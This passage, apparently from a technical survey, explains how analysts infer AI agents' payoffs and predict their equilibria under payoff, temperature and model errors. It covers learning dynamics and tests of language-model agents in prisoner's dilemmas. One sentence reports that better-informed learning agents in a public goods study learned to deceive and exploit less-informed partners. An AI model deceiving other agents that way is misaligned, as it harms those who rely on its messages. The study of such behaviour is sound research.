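The analyst can now infer how strong a preference is from the frequencies, but only if τ is known. Suppose both agents share 90% of the time. This implies x = 2.5 if τ = 0.5, and x = 1.4 if τ = 1. Both estimates fit the log perfectly, but joint Guard is risk-dominant under the first and joint Share under the second.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) analyses this problem in two-agent zero-sum games. Behaviour in these games depends only on the ratio of payoffs to temperature, so a careful agent playing for small stakes behaves like a careless one playing for large stakes. In the paper's simulations, the relative sizes of the estimated payoff parameters remained accurate even when the assumed scale was wrong by a factor of ten. An error in scale alone would be harmless, but the analyst in the example above has fixed two payoffs at 4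 and 0, so the whole error goes into the estimate of x.

Even when the temperature is known, there are too few equations to determine the payoffs. If two agents have ten actions each, their action frequencies provide 18 equations, but a zero-sum game has 100 unknown payoffs. The analyst must therefore assume some structure, such as that each payoff is a weighted sum of a few known features. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives an exact condition under which this assumption leaves only one possible payoff table.

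Even when there are enough equations, small errors in the frequencies can reverse an inferred preference. In a numerical example from Freihaut and Ramponi, two hunters have the same payoffs, but one is twice as noisy as the other. The noisier hunter chooses Stag about 78% of the time, and the other about 89%. An analyst who knows both temperatures can work out that Stag is better by 3 against Stag, and Hare is better by 1 against Hare. But if the noisier hunter's frequency is measured as 76%, an ordinary sampling error with 400 observations, the same calculation would imply that Stag is better against Hare too, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that joint Hare is not an equilibrium.

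*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines the three usual assumptions about a single agent's behaviour: that the agent is optimal, that it makes noisy choices of the kind above, or that it values randomness as well as reward. All three are much simpler than human behaviour. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that very mild errors in the assumption can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. The paper counts two reward functions as equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, so these errors affect the inferred preferences between policies, not just the scale of the reward.

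An analyst who misjudges an agent's patience can also misjudge its objectives. Suppose an agent discounts rewards by 10% per step and is equally likely to take 1 point now or wait ten steps for a prize. The prize must be worth about 2.9 points to it, but an analyst who assumes a 1% discount per step would put the value at 1.1. Trying to learn the agent's rationality from the same log doesn't solve the problem. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both the reward and the behavioural model from one set of data.

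### Observing agents in different situations

An analyst can learn more about an agent's objectives by seeing how it responds to different partners. Suppose two equally noisy agents each have a partner that shares 90% of the time. The first agent gains 1 by sharing with a partner that shares and loses 3 by sharing with one that guards. The second gains 0.7 and loses 0.3 in the same situations. Both gain 0.6 on average from sharing, so they behave identically. With a partner that shares half the time, however, the first would lose 1 on average by sharing and the second would gain 0.2.

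Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader that commits to a policy and a follower that responds to it. They prove that observing responses to a single policy may not be enough for the leader to plan well, even with unlimited data. If the leader chooses its policies to reveal as much as possible, its loss from planning with an estimate of the follower's reward shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of interactions. A platform that runs its own agents may be able to run such experiments, but an outside observer usually can't. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study single agents and need fewer demonstrations because they choose which environments to observe the agent in.

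The situations must also differ enough. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, consider a rival that enters a market with probability 0.500, 0.501 or 0.502. In theory, three such policies can be enough to determine a firm's payoffs, but an analyst could hardly measure the differences in the firm's response. With a tenth of the variation in rivals' behaviour, the analyst needs about 100 times as much data, or 10,000 times as much if the payoff depends on what two rivals do jointly.

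Liu and Lin check this with data on American Airlines and Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter in the sample, so there were few examples of how American behaved without it. Among the effects that depended on Southwest's actions, even the easiest to estimate had a range of plausible values about six times as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Narrowing it to the width of the observed range would require about 35 times as much information.

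Practical methods for larger environments have improved. *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) estimates the value of each agent's actions, averaged over what the other agents do. In three simulated environments, it reports gains over earlier methods, often of more than two- to fivefold. Researchers can check the estimates against the true rewards in a simulation, but an analyst who has only a log of how other firms' agents behaved cannot.

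### Predicting behaviour under new rules

Analysts often infer payoffs because they want to know what agents would do if the rules changed. The standard method infers the agents' types from their behaviour under the old rules, then finds the equilibrium of the new game for those types. Peysakhovich, Kroer and Lerer (2019), in *Robust Multi-agent Counterfactual Prediction*, identify four assumptions behind it:

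1. The agents are in equilibrium under the old rules and will reach one under the new rules.
2. Only one distribution of types, with one equilibrium, could have produced the observed actions.
3. The new game has only one equilibrium for those types.
4. The analyst has the correct form of the agents' payoffs in both games.

The Share and Guard game can easily violate the second and third. Suppose two agents always share, and an operator plans a fee that would reduce the payoff for joint sharing from 4 to 3. The log is consistent with any x up to 4. If x is 3.5, both agents will guard once the fee applies, but if x is 1, they may both keep sharing or both guard.

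Peysakhovich and colleagues relax all four assumptions with an imaginary "revelation game", which has one player for each action in the log. Each player reports a type and an action for the new game, and tries to minimise the larger of two regrets. The first is how much more the reported type could have earned under the old rules by choosing a different action from the one in the log. The second is how much more that type could earn under the new rules by choosing a different action from the one reported, given the other players' reports. If the standard assumptions hold, then in the game's only equilibrium every player reports its true type and the action it would really take under the new rules.

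The analyst then looks at epsilon-equilibria of the revelation game, which allow each regret to be as large as epsilon. This covers slightly careless agents and slightly wrong payoffs. The lowest and highest values of a chosen quantity, such as revenue, among these epsilon-equilibria are the pessimistic and optimistic predictions. More data would shrink an ordinary margin of error, but it would not remove the part of this range that comes from a wrong model. A Bayes correlated equilibrium also gives a range, but by varying the agents' information rather than their types and mistakes.

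Computing the exact range is NP-hard, even with two actions in the log and one possible type for each. Peysakhovich and colleagues therefore adapt fictitious play, a procedure in which players repeatedly respond to the others' average past behaviour. In each round, every player chooses from the reports that would keep its regret within epsilon, picking the one that makes the predicted quantity lowest (or highest, for the optimistic end). If the process converges, it has found an epsilon-equilibrium that no player could make more extreme by changing only its own report, apart from borderline cases. Several players might still make it more extreme by changing their reports together, so the true range can be wider than the computed one. There is also no proof that the process always converges.

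### Auctions, schools and votes

Peysakhovich and colleagues first simulated 1,000 bids in a two-bidder auction where the winner pays its own bid. The bidders' values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each bidder followed the equilibrium strategy of bidding half its value. The researchers wanted to predict how much revenue the seller would earn in other kinds of auction, such as one where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

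Even an epsilon of 0.01, which the paper puts at 4% of the winner's average gain, gave a range of predicted revenue much wider than the statistical margin of error. If every bidder in the second-price auction bids 0.14 too little, each loses only about 0.01, because a slightly low bid rarely changes who wins. But the seller can lose up to 0.14 from an average revenue of 0.33. The bids made under the old rules leave similar uncertainty about bidders' values, since an epsilon of 0.01 allows each value to be 0.14 lower than twice the bid. The pessimistic prediction combines both errors. The results also depended heavily on the highest value the analyst considered possible.

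In a second test, the original auction was second-price with a reserve of 0.5, the lowest price the seller would accept. A bidder that values the item below the reserve can't profit from winning and loses nothing by bidding any amount below it, so its bid gives no clue to its value. If the seller removed the reserve and everyone bid their value, average revenue could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.54, even with epsilon at zero. The range was narrower for new reserves above 0.5, where those unknown values matter less.

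The school-choice experiment had three students and three schools, A, B and C. Every student valued A at 5, B at 4 and C at 0. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives as many students as possible their first choice, a student may do better by listing B first to avoid competing for A. In the symmetric equilibrium, each student does this with probability 1/3. Under the alternative, random serial dictatorship, students choose in random order and have no reason to misreport their preferences.

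An analyst who sees the Boston reports can't tell whether a student who lists B first is being strategic or really prefers B. Switching to serial dictatorship might therefore make reports more honest or leave their honesty unchanged. If all the students prefer A, total welfare stays at 9. But if two prefer A and one prefers B, and all report honestly, total welfare falls from 10 to an average of about 9.7. The opposite switch was much easier to predict because reports under serial dictatorship are honest, so the analyst can infer that everyone prefers A. Moving to Boston then always made reports less honest and left welfare unchanged.

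In the third experiment, groups of 11 people chose a point between 0 and 1, and each person wanted it close to their own ideal. Peysakhovich and colleagues looked for the lowest and highest ideal points that could explain the reports. When the group used the mean report, people with a wide range of ideals exaggerated to 0 or 1, so the reports didn't identify their ideals. People do best by reporting truthfully under two other rules, which are using the median, or using the mean but charging people for the effect of their report on everyone else. The two rules differed greatly in robustness. Under the median rule, a false report often doesn't change the outcome. If the others' ideals are spread evenly, then in about 85% of groups someone whose ideal is 0 could report 0.3 without affecting the result. Under the mean rule with the charge, any false report also changes what the person pays.

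The method covers only mistakes that reduce an agent's payoff slightly. Peysakhovich and colleagues note that people's mistakes can be systematic and reduce their payoffs substantially, and a small epsilon would not include those.

### Estimating payoffs by simulation

An analyst who can run the agents, or copies of them, does not need to infer their objectives from their choices. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, the analyst simulates every combination of a set of strategies many times, records each agent's average payoff, and solves the resulting table like any other game. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) shows how to guarantee the accuracy of the result.

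Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from the true mean. Suppose the payoffs in single runs lie in a range of width c, and the analyst estimates K payoffs from m runs of each combination. With probability at least 1 − β, every estimate is then within

δ = c √(ln(2K/β)/(2m))

of the true average. By the 2-delta bound, every equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2δ-equilibrium of the simulated one, and the reverse also holds.

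In the Share and Guard game, two agents and four combinations make K = 8. If payoffs in single runs vary between 0 and 4, and the analyst wants 95% confidence, the bound gives these figures:

| Runs of each combination | Largest payoff error (δ) | Epsilon (2δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.68 | 1.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If the estimated averages are 4 for joint Share and 3 for guarding against a sharing partner, an agent appears to lose 1 by leaving joint Share. After 1,000 runs of each combination, the analyst can be confident that the loss is real, but after 100 runs, sampling error could account for all of it.

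The number of strategy combinations is a bigger obstacle than the accuracy of each estimate. Ten agents with five strategies each have nearly 10 million combinations to simulate, although each combination needs only about four times as many runs as in the small game to reach the same accuracy. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues therefore also use a bound that accounts for how payoffs in different combinations vary together. In their tests, the estimates were accurate more often than the theory guaranteed.

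Other predictions may require more accurate payoffs. *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (2022) shows that if a quantity can change by up to λ times the payoff error, the payoffs must be λ times as accurate as the prediction. The total payoff of ten agents can be off by ten times the error in each, so predicting it to within 0.1 requires payoffs accurate to within 0.01. Estimating payoffs that accurately takes 100 times as many simulation runs as estimating them to within 0.1.

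### Payoffs that old behaviour leaves open

These guarantees cover sampling error, but not errors in choosing what to measure. A simulator might score an agent by its training reward when the agent has learned a different goal. More runs would then give a more precise estimate of the wrong payoff. The bound also applies only to the strategies the analyst simulated, and an agent might gain far more than 2δ by switching to one nobody tried.

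A change of rules can make payoffs matter that never affected the old behaviour. Suppose an operator starts cutting off network access for any agent that guards. If access was never at stake before, any value the agent might place on it fits the log equally well, and an epsilon chosen for small errors in x won't cover that range of values. In a market-entry example, *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) keeps the existing firms' unobserved payoff components the same when a third firm arrives, but places no restriction on the newcomer's. An analyst must either report the full range of outcomes this allows or get new evidence, for instance by trying the new rule on a few agents first.

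## Agents that learn and whether they reach the predicted equilibrium

No agent has a reason to leave an equilibrium, but that doesn't explain how agents reach one. Many AI agents learn their behaviour by trial and error, and an equilibrium predicts what they will do only if their learning ends there. Besides moving the equilibria, payoff errors can therefore change which one the agents reach, or whether they reach one at all.

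### Where learning leads in Share and Guard

Under a simple learning rule, an agent plays an action more often if it pays better than the agent's current average, and less often if it pays worse. Biologists use the same rule, the replicator dynamics, to model evolution. If both agents currently share with probability p, then p changes at the rate

p(1 − p)(4p − x).

The last factor is the advantage of Share over Guard, which is positive when p is above x/4 and negative when p is below it. With x = 3, agents that start at p = 0.8 end up always sharing, and agents that start at p = 0.7 end up always guarding. The mixed equilibrium at p = 0.75 separates these two outcomes. It is a poor prediction for these agents because even the slightest disturbance pushes them away from it.

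An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. If x is 3 but the analyst uses 2.8, the predicted dividing line is 0.70 instead of 0.75, so the forecast is wrong only for agents that start between 0.70 and 0.75. That is 5% of pairs if their common starting points are spread evenly from 0 to 1. But if a developer starts every pair from the same model, which shares with probability 0.72, the forecast is wrong for all of them.

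Agents that start by sharing with probability 0.5 learn to share if x is below 2 and to guard if x is above 2, so they reach the risk-dominant equilibrium without reasoning about each other's beliefs. If the two agents start with different probabilities of sharing, a high probability for one can compensate for a lower probability for the other. With x = 3, an agent that starts at 0.9 reaches joint Share with a partner that starts at 0.55, but not with one that starts at 0.53.

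### Exploration and sudden jumps

Learning agents usually also try actions that look worse, in case their estimates are wrong. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, study this with smooth Q-learning. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a running estimate of how good each action is. The smooth version adds a term to the replicator dynamics that pulls the agent towards choosing all its actions equally often. In the Share and Guard game, p then changes at the rate

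p(1 − p)[4p − x − δ ln(p/(1 − p))],

where δ is the exploration rate. Learning stops where the expression in square brackets is zero, which is a quantal response equilibrium with temperature δ. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that smooth Q-learning always approaches such equilibria in potential games, of which Share and Guard is one. The difficulty is to predict which equilibrium it will be.

With x = 3 and δ = 0.2, agents that start out sharing settle at a sharing probability of about 99%. If δ rises slowly to 0.27, the probability falls to 95%. When δ reaches about 0.279, the high-sharing equilibrium merges with the unstable one below it and both disappear. The agents then drop to the only equilibrium left, where they share about twice in 100,000 rounds. Reducing δ to zero afterwards doesn't bring sharing back, because the agents are deep in the basin of attraction of joint Guard.

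Leonardos and Piliouras found the same jump in simulations of a stag hunt whose best responses match those of Share and Guard at x = 2.4. Agents that began near joint Stag moved to joint Hare when exploration rose, and stayed there when it fell again. In coordination games where both agents prefer the same equilibrium, enough exploration by just one agent leads both to the risk-dominant equilibrium, even if they prefer the other one. Where the agents prefer different equilibria, the result depends on when and how much each explores. Exploration can also help, for instance by moving agents from joint Guard to joint Share when x is 1. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that exploration can raise or lower the agents' eventual payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor.

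The experiments vary exploration rather than payoffs, but the equation implies similar jumps when x changes. With δ fixed at 0.25, agents that have learned to share do so 97% of the time at x = 3 and 93% of the time just before x reaches 3.07. Above 3.07 they almost never share, and sharing does not recover until x falls below 0.93. Without exploration, joint Share would remain an equilibrium up to x = 4. An analyst who estimated x as 3 when it was really 3.1 would have both values well below that limit, but would predict 97% sharing from agents that almost never share.

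Rescaling all the payoffs does not affect Nash equilibria, but it can change the outcome for these learners. With x = 3 and an exploration rate of 0.25, halving all the payoffs has the same effect as raising the rate to 0.5, which removes the high-sharing equilibrium. An analyst therefore needs to know how large the rewards are relative to the exploration rate, as well as the preferences they represent.

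### Cycles and chaos

Share and Guard is a small game in which learning settles down. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, tested whether this is typical by generating two-agent games with many actions and random payoffs. The agents' strategies converged in some cases but cycled or moved chaotically in others. Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended this work to more agents.

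In this model, each agent keeps a score for every action. After each round, it reduces all the scores by a fraction α, its rate of forgetting, and then adds what each action would have earned. It chooses actions with higher scores more often, and a second parameter, β, determines how strongly it favours them. When both parameters are small, the learning rule becomes smooth Q-learning with an exploration rate of α/β.

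Agents with a high α/β settle on a single equilibrium wherever they start. With a low α/β, the result depends on how far the agents' interests conflict. If their payoffs tend to rise and fall together, there are many stable equilibria, and the starting point determines which one they reach. If one agent's gain tends to be another's loss, chaos is common. The range of parameters that produces it grows with the number of agents. For unrelated payoffs and very many actions, Sanders and colleagues calculate that n agents settle on a single equilibrium only if α/β is above

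√(e(n − 1)),

where e is about 2.718. In the model's units, that is 1.6 for two agents and 4.9 for ten. More exploration makes behaviour steadier, but it also moves the resting point away from the Nash equilibria of the game.

Long observation doesn't always reveal whether agents have settled. In some simulations, behaviour looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly converged. In others, the probability of an action varied by a factor of up to 10²⁰, so an agent could use it often for a while and then almost never. Since chaos magnifies small differences, a tiny error in the payoffs or starting point would eventually ruin a round-by-round forecast.

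Random payoffs lack the structure of most real games, and Sanders and colleagues note that they studied only one family of learning rules. They could simulate five agents with only four actions each, and relied on calculations for larger games. Their results give us reason not to assume that learning will converge in a competitive game with many agents, but they don't show that any particular market or network of AI agents will be chaotic.

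Agents' behaviour can be predictable on average over time even when it is unpredictable at each step. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action in hindsight. If every agent's average regret shrinks to zero, their joint play, averaged over time, approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. The price-of-anarchy bounds for smooth games apply to this set. Smooth Q-learning has low regret when the value of exploration is counted, so the bounds hold approximately for it if it explores little.

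Knowing only that agents have low regret does little to predict which actions they will choose. In Share and Guard, low regret is consistent with any frequency of sharing from 0% to 100%. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, rely on an earlier proof that for every coarse correlated equilibrium of a two-agent game, some pair of no-regret learners converges to it. They also show that even when such learners cooperate well with one another, a newcomer may fail to cooperate with them. The learners might open with an agreed sequence of actions and choose safe actions with any partner that gets it wrong. The newcomer would have to learn the sequence by watching them.

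### Games close to a potential game

Even in a game with four joint actions, payoff errors can prevent learning from ever settling when it otherwise would. The next table simplifies an example from *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) and lists the row agent's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 0.01, 2 |

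The agents take turns, and each switches whenever the other action would give it a higher payoff. They end at Down and Right, where neither can gain by switching. If the 0.01 is changed to −0.01, they cycle forever instead. From Down and Right, the row agent switches to Up, the column agent to Left, the row agent back to Down and the column agent back to Right. Down and Right is still a 0.01-equilibrium, as the 2-delta bound requires, but the agents don't stay there, and elsewhere in the cycle the column agent can gain 2 by switching.

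A second example from Candogan and colleagues has three actions and uses fictitious play, in which each agent responds to how often the other has played each action. Again, changing some payoffs by 0.01 turns convergence into a cycle. Each agent repeats one action until that action makes up about 99% of its past play, then switches to the next, so each spell lasts roughly 100 times as long as all the play before it. An analyst reading the log during one of these spells would probably conclude that the agents had settled.

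Candogan and colleagues prove that if a game is close enough to a potential game, agents that keep switching to better actions end up in approximate equilibrium. They define the distance between two games as the largest difference, across all agents and possible switches, in how much an agent gains by switching. An analyst can find the closest potential game with convex optimisation, a standard numerical method. If its distance is d and there are h joint actions, the agents eventually stay within the set of dh-equilibria, where no agent can gain more than dh by changing only its own action.

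Errors in x don't matter here, because Share and Guard is a potential game even if the agents have different values of x. If joint Share instead pays one agent 4 and the other 4.1, the game's distance from a potential game is 0.025. Since there are four joint actions, the agents end where neither can gain more than 0.1 by switching. At x = 3, only joint Share and joint Guard meet that condition, so the predictions don't change.

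The guarantee weakens quickly in larger games because it depends on the number of joint actions, and ten agents with two actions each have 1,024. The result for fictitious play depends on the number of agents instead. If the game has finitely many equilibria and is close enough to a potential game, the frequencies of the agents' actions end up near one of those equilibria.

Candogan and colleagues also study logit response, in which agents revise their actions one at a time and occasionally choose a worse one. In a potential game, the share of time the agents spend at each joint action is proportional to the exponential of its potential divided by a noise parameter. With a noise parameter of 0.1 in Share and Guard, they spend 88% of their time at joint Share if x is 1.9 and 12% if x is 2.1. The shares are similar in a nearby game if its distance from the potential game is small relative to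 the noise parameter.

Such long-run predictions may take a very long time to come true. At x = 2 and noise of 0.1, an agent whose partner guards switches to Share only about once in 500 million revisions. In any run of realistic length, the agents' starting point predicts their behaviour better than the long-run prediction does.

### Learning with a model that cannot be right

The agents so far learn which actions pay. Others learn a model of their surroundings and act on it, and the model may leave out something that matters. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium for such agents. Each agent has a set of possible models, none of which need be true. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, each agent's strategy is optimal given its beliefs, and it believes only in the models that best fit what it observes. The best-fitting models minimise

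K(θ) = Σ σ(a) · E[ln(Q(y | a)/Qθ(y | a))].

Here σ(a) is the probability that the agent plays action a, y is what it then observes, Q gives the true probabilities of y, and Qθ gives those under model θ. The formula applies to an agent that receives no information before acting. The sum weights each action by how often the agent plays it, so the agent's behaviour affects which model fits best, and that model affects its behaviour.

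In the following Share and Guard example, agent A makes a kind of mistake that Esponda and Pouzo cover as a special case. A always has x = 3. Agent B has x = 1 on routine tasks and x = 5 on sensitive ones, which make up 20% of tasks. Both can see which kind of task they face, but A models B as sharing with the same probability on every task. If B shares on routine tasks and guards on sensitive ones, the best-fitting probability is 0.8, which is above A's threshold of 0.75. A therefore shares every time, including on sensitive tasks, where it gets 0 instead of the 3 it would get by guarding. B's behaviour is optimal too, so this is a Berk-Nash equilibrium.

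If 30% of tasks are sensitive, the best-fitting probability is at most 0.7, so A always guards. B then has no reason to share on routine tasks either, so the agents never share. If A's model were correct, they could share on routine tasks and guard on sensitive ones in both cases. An analyst who knew every payoff but not the flaw in A's model could therefore fail to predict that the agents never share.

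A learning agent may also have no single action to settle on. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a seller can charge 2 or 10 and sells an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high price. The seller believes that demand is a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. It has therefore ruled out the values that fit its actual average sales, a = 42 and b = 4.

1. If the seller always charges 2, its best-fitting model is a = 40 and b = 3. This predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for revenue of 100 instead of 68, so it wants to charge 10.
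2. If it always charges 10, it sees that sales are low there. Every model that fits this makes the low price look better, so it wants to charge 2.
3. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, it charges 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 otherwise. The best-fitting model has a = 40 and b = 10/3, which predicts revenue of about 66.7 at either price.

This example also shows why the theory needs small payoff perturbations for behaviour to settle. At the equilibrium belief, the seller is indifferent between the two prices, so the slightest change in its estimates would make it switch entirely to one of them. Its beliefs could converge while its prices kept jumping. Esponda and Pouzo therefore add small private bonuses to the payoffs, as in Harsanyi's purification theorem. The probability of each price then changes smoothly with the seller's beliefs, so if the beliefs converge, the behaviour does too.

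"Berk-Nash Equilibrium: A Framework for Modeling Agents with Misspecified Models" proves that if the behaviour of agents that learn by Bayesian updating settles, it settles on a Berk-Nash equilibrium of the perturbed game. The paper does not prove that behaviour will settle. The result also assumes that each agent treats its surroundings as unchanging, although the other agents are learning at the same time.

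A correct set of models leads agents back to Nash equilibrium only if their observations also reveal the results of actions they haven't tried. For example, B always shares if it has x = −1. If A has x = 3, expects B to guard and sees only its own payoff, A can guard for ever, receiving 3 each time, and never learn that sharing would give it 4.

An agent with a wrong model can also make the right choice. Esponda and Pouzo compare two workers who misunderstand a tax whose rate rises with income. One believes that every extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate, but estimates that rate correctly around its usual income and so works the right amount. The other mistakes the average rate for the rate on extra income and works too much. An analyst therefore needs to know how the model is wrong and whether the error affects the comparison that determines the agent's choice.

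### Learners unsure how far their interests align

Researchers have also trained agents that can't tell exactly what game they are playing. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) uses a public goods game in which two agents have 4 coins each. Each agent either keeps its coins or invests them. The game multiplies the invested coins by a factor f and divides the result equally between the two agents.

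When f is 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 6 if both invest and 4 if neither does, but a lone investor gets 3 while its partner gets 7. When f is above 2, investing is best whatever the other agent does, and when f is below 1, even joint investment leaves both worse off. An agent that knew f exactly and cared only about its own payoff would therefore invest only when f is above 2. But each agent saw f only with random noise added, and had to learn one policy for the whole range of games.

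Orzan and colleagues found that this uncertainty substantially reduced cooperation, even in games where investing was best for each agent. An analyst who solved each game separately would have predicted full investment whenever f was above 2. Agents may have cooperated less because an agent that sees a high f must allow for the chance that the true value is lower. In the competitive games, the agents kept defecting.

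Two additions brought cooperation back up. One was a reputation system in which agents gained good standing by cooperating with partners in good standing and defecting against the rest. It used the true value of f to decide when this rule applied, which is information a deployed system might not have. The other was an extra reward equal to what the agent would get by playing against itself. At f = 1.5, investing costs an agent 1 in actual payoff but raises the self-play payoff by 2, so the agent should invest if the actual payoff has a weight below two thirds. Because the extra reward changes the agent's objective, an analyst who left it out would predict defection.

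Orzan, Acar and colleagues later let the agents learn to send messages (*Learning in public goods games*, 2025). Communication could increase cooperation when all the agents were equally uncertain, but when only some were uncertain, the better-informed agents learned to deceive and exploit the others. The effect of communication therefore depends on what each agent knows, which an analyst can't infer from the payoffs.

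*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that incentives tuned to one scale of rewards may fail on another. At x = 3, a bonus of 1 for sharing lowers the threshold for sharing from 0.75 to 0.5. If all the other payoffs become ten times as large, the same bonus lowers it only to 0.725. In the paper's method, agents exchange incentives based on differences between their rewards instead of fixed amounts. The incentives therefore scale with the rewards, and the designer doesn't need to know the scale in advance.

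## Tests with language-model agents in games

Developers usually give a language-model agent its objective in words. A prompt might describe the Share and Guard game, list the payoffs and tell the model to earn as many points as it can. An analyst who can read the prompt knows the stated payoffs, but these may not fully describe the model's preferences. Training also shapes what the model does, and may have left it with a preference for cooperating, or even for a particular letter of the alphabet.

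Suppose x = 3 and training has made sharing worth 1 extra point to the model. This bonus is fixed, so it matters less if the prompt multiplies every payoff by ten. If the prompt divides every payoff by ten, the model shares regardless of what it expects others to do, because the bonus outweighs anything it could gain by not sharing. An agent that cares only about the payoffs would behave the same after rescaling, so a change in behaviour is a sign that something else matters to the model.

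Researchers can test in two ways whether a model acts on the payoffs in its prompt. They can rescale the payoffs, rename the actions or change the story around the game, and check that the model's behaviour stays the same. They can also change a payoff so that a different action becomes best, and check that the behaviour changes. A model that always cooperated would pass the first test while ignoring the payoffs, so an analyst needs both.

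### The same prompt with different models

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, using the same wording for every model and random names for the options. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompt includes the number of rounds, which is ten, so every Nash equilibrium leads to defection in every round. The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

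But the models did not all face the same opponents. Sixteen mostly smaller models played both one another and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Nine larger models, including Opus 4.6, played only fixed strategies. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent had defected, so its average depends heavily on its opponents. GPT-5 Nano's figures were 2.1% and 1.0%, so more cooperative opponents would not have closed the gap. The larger models also played only one trial for each combination of game and opponent. The paper lists about 57,900 trials across its two experiments but gives the total as 51,906.

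Early experiments suggested simple generalisations about how models play. The three models tested in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) rarely defected first. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) paired GPT-4 with an agent that defected once and then cooperated. According to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 was unusually unforgiving and defected permanently after its partner defected once. Some newer models behave similarly. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, cooperated 83.6% of the time after cooperation and 0.3% after defection. But LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%), which no standard strategy would explain.

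A model's successor may also behave quite differently. In Affonso's data, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. An analyst who kept the same payoff table for the newer model would have badly mispredicted cooperation in both cases.

### Rescaling the payoffs

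*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the size of the payoffs affects cooperation. Two copies of a model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, presented as a criminal interrogation. Each got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They used five models and five languages, and told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. This gave 10,000 games, with 200 for each model at each scale.

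| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Range (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | 63.6 |

Some variation between scales would occur by chance, so Han and colleagues also shuffled the scale labels at random. The shuffled data almost never produced ranges as large as those in the table. Averaging the five models hides much of the effect. The average varied by only 15.4 points because the models' cooperation rates often moved in opposite directions.

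Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, and GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the stakes rose. The largest changes occurred at the low end of the scale. Two simple explanations do not fit these results. A fixed preference for cooperating should have the most influence when the stakes are small, so cooperation should, if anything, fall as the penalties grow. A noisy agent, as in a quantal response equilibrium, would choose almost at random when the stakes are tiny and defect more as they grow. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process unusual numbers such as 0.02 differently, that the story and the personality instruction do not scale with the penalties, that developers' training methods differ, or that models have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

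The scale also changed the effect of the personality instruction. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told that they were selfish than when told that they were cooperative. For Gemini, the cooperative instruction lowered cooperation by 46 points at those scales but raised it by 22 points at the others. Qwen and Grok showed the reversed effect at every scale. This may be because a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation sounds like one who helps the police, but the experiment did not test this. An operator who used such an instruction without testing its effect could get the opposite of the intended behaviour.

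The models also responded less to their partners than the theory of repeated games suggests. In all five, an agent's own previous action influenced its next choice more than its partner's previous action did, and Qwen was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. Play in most games did not exactly match any of four textbook strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat, and repeating an action only if it has just gone well.

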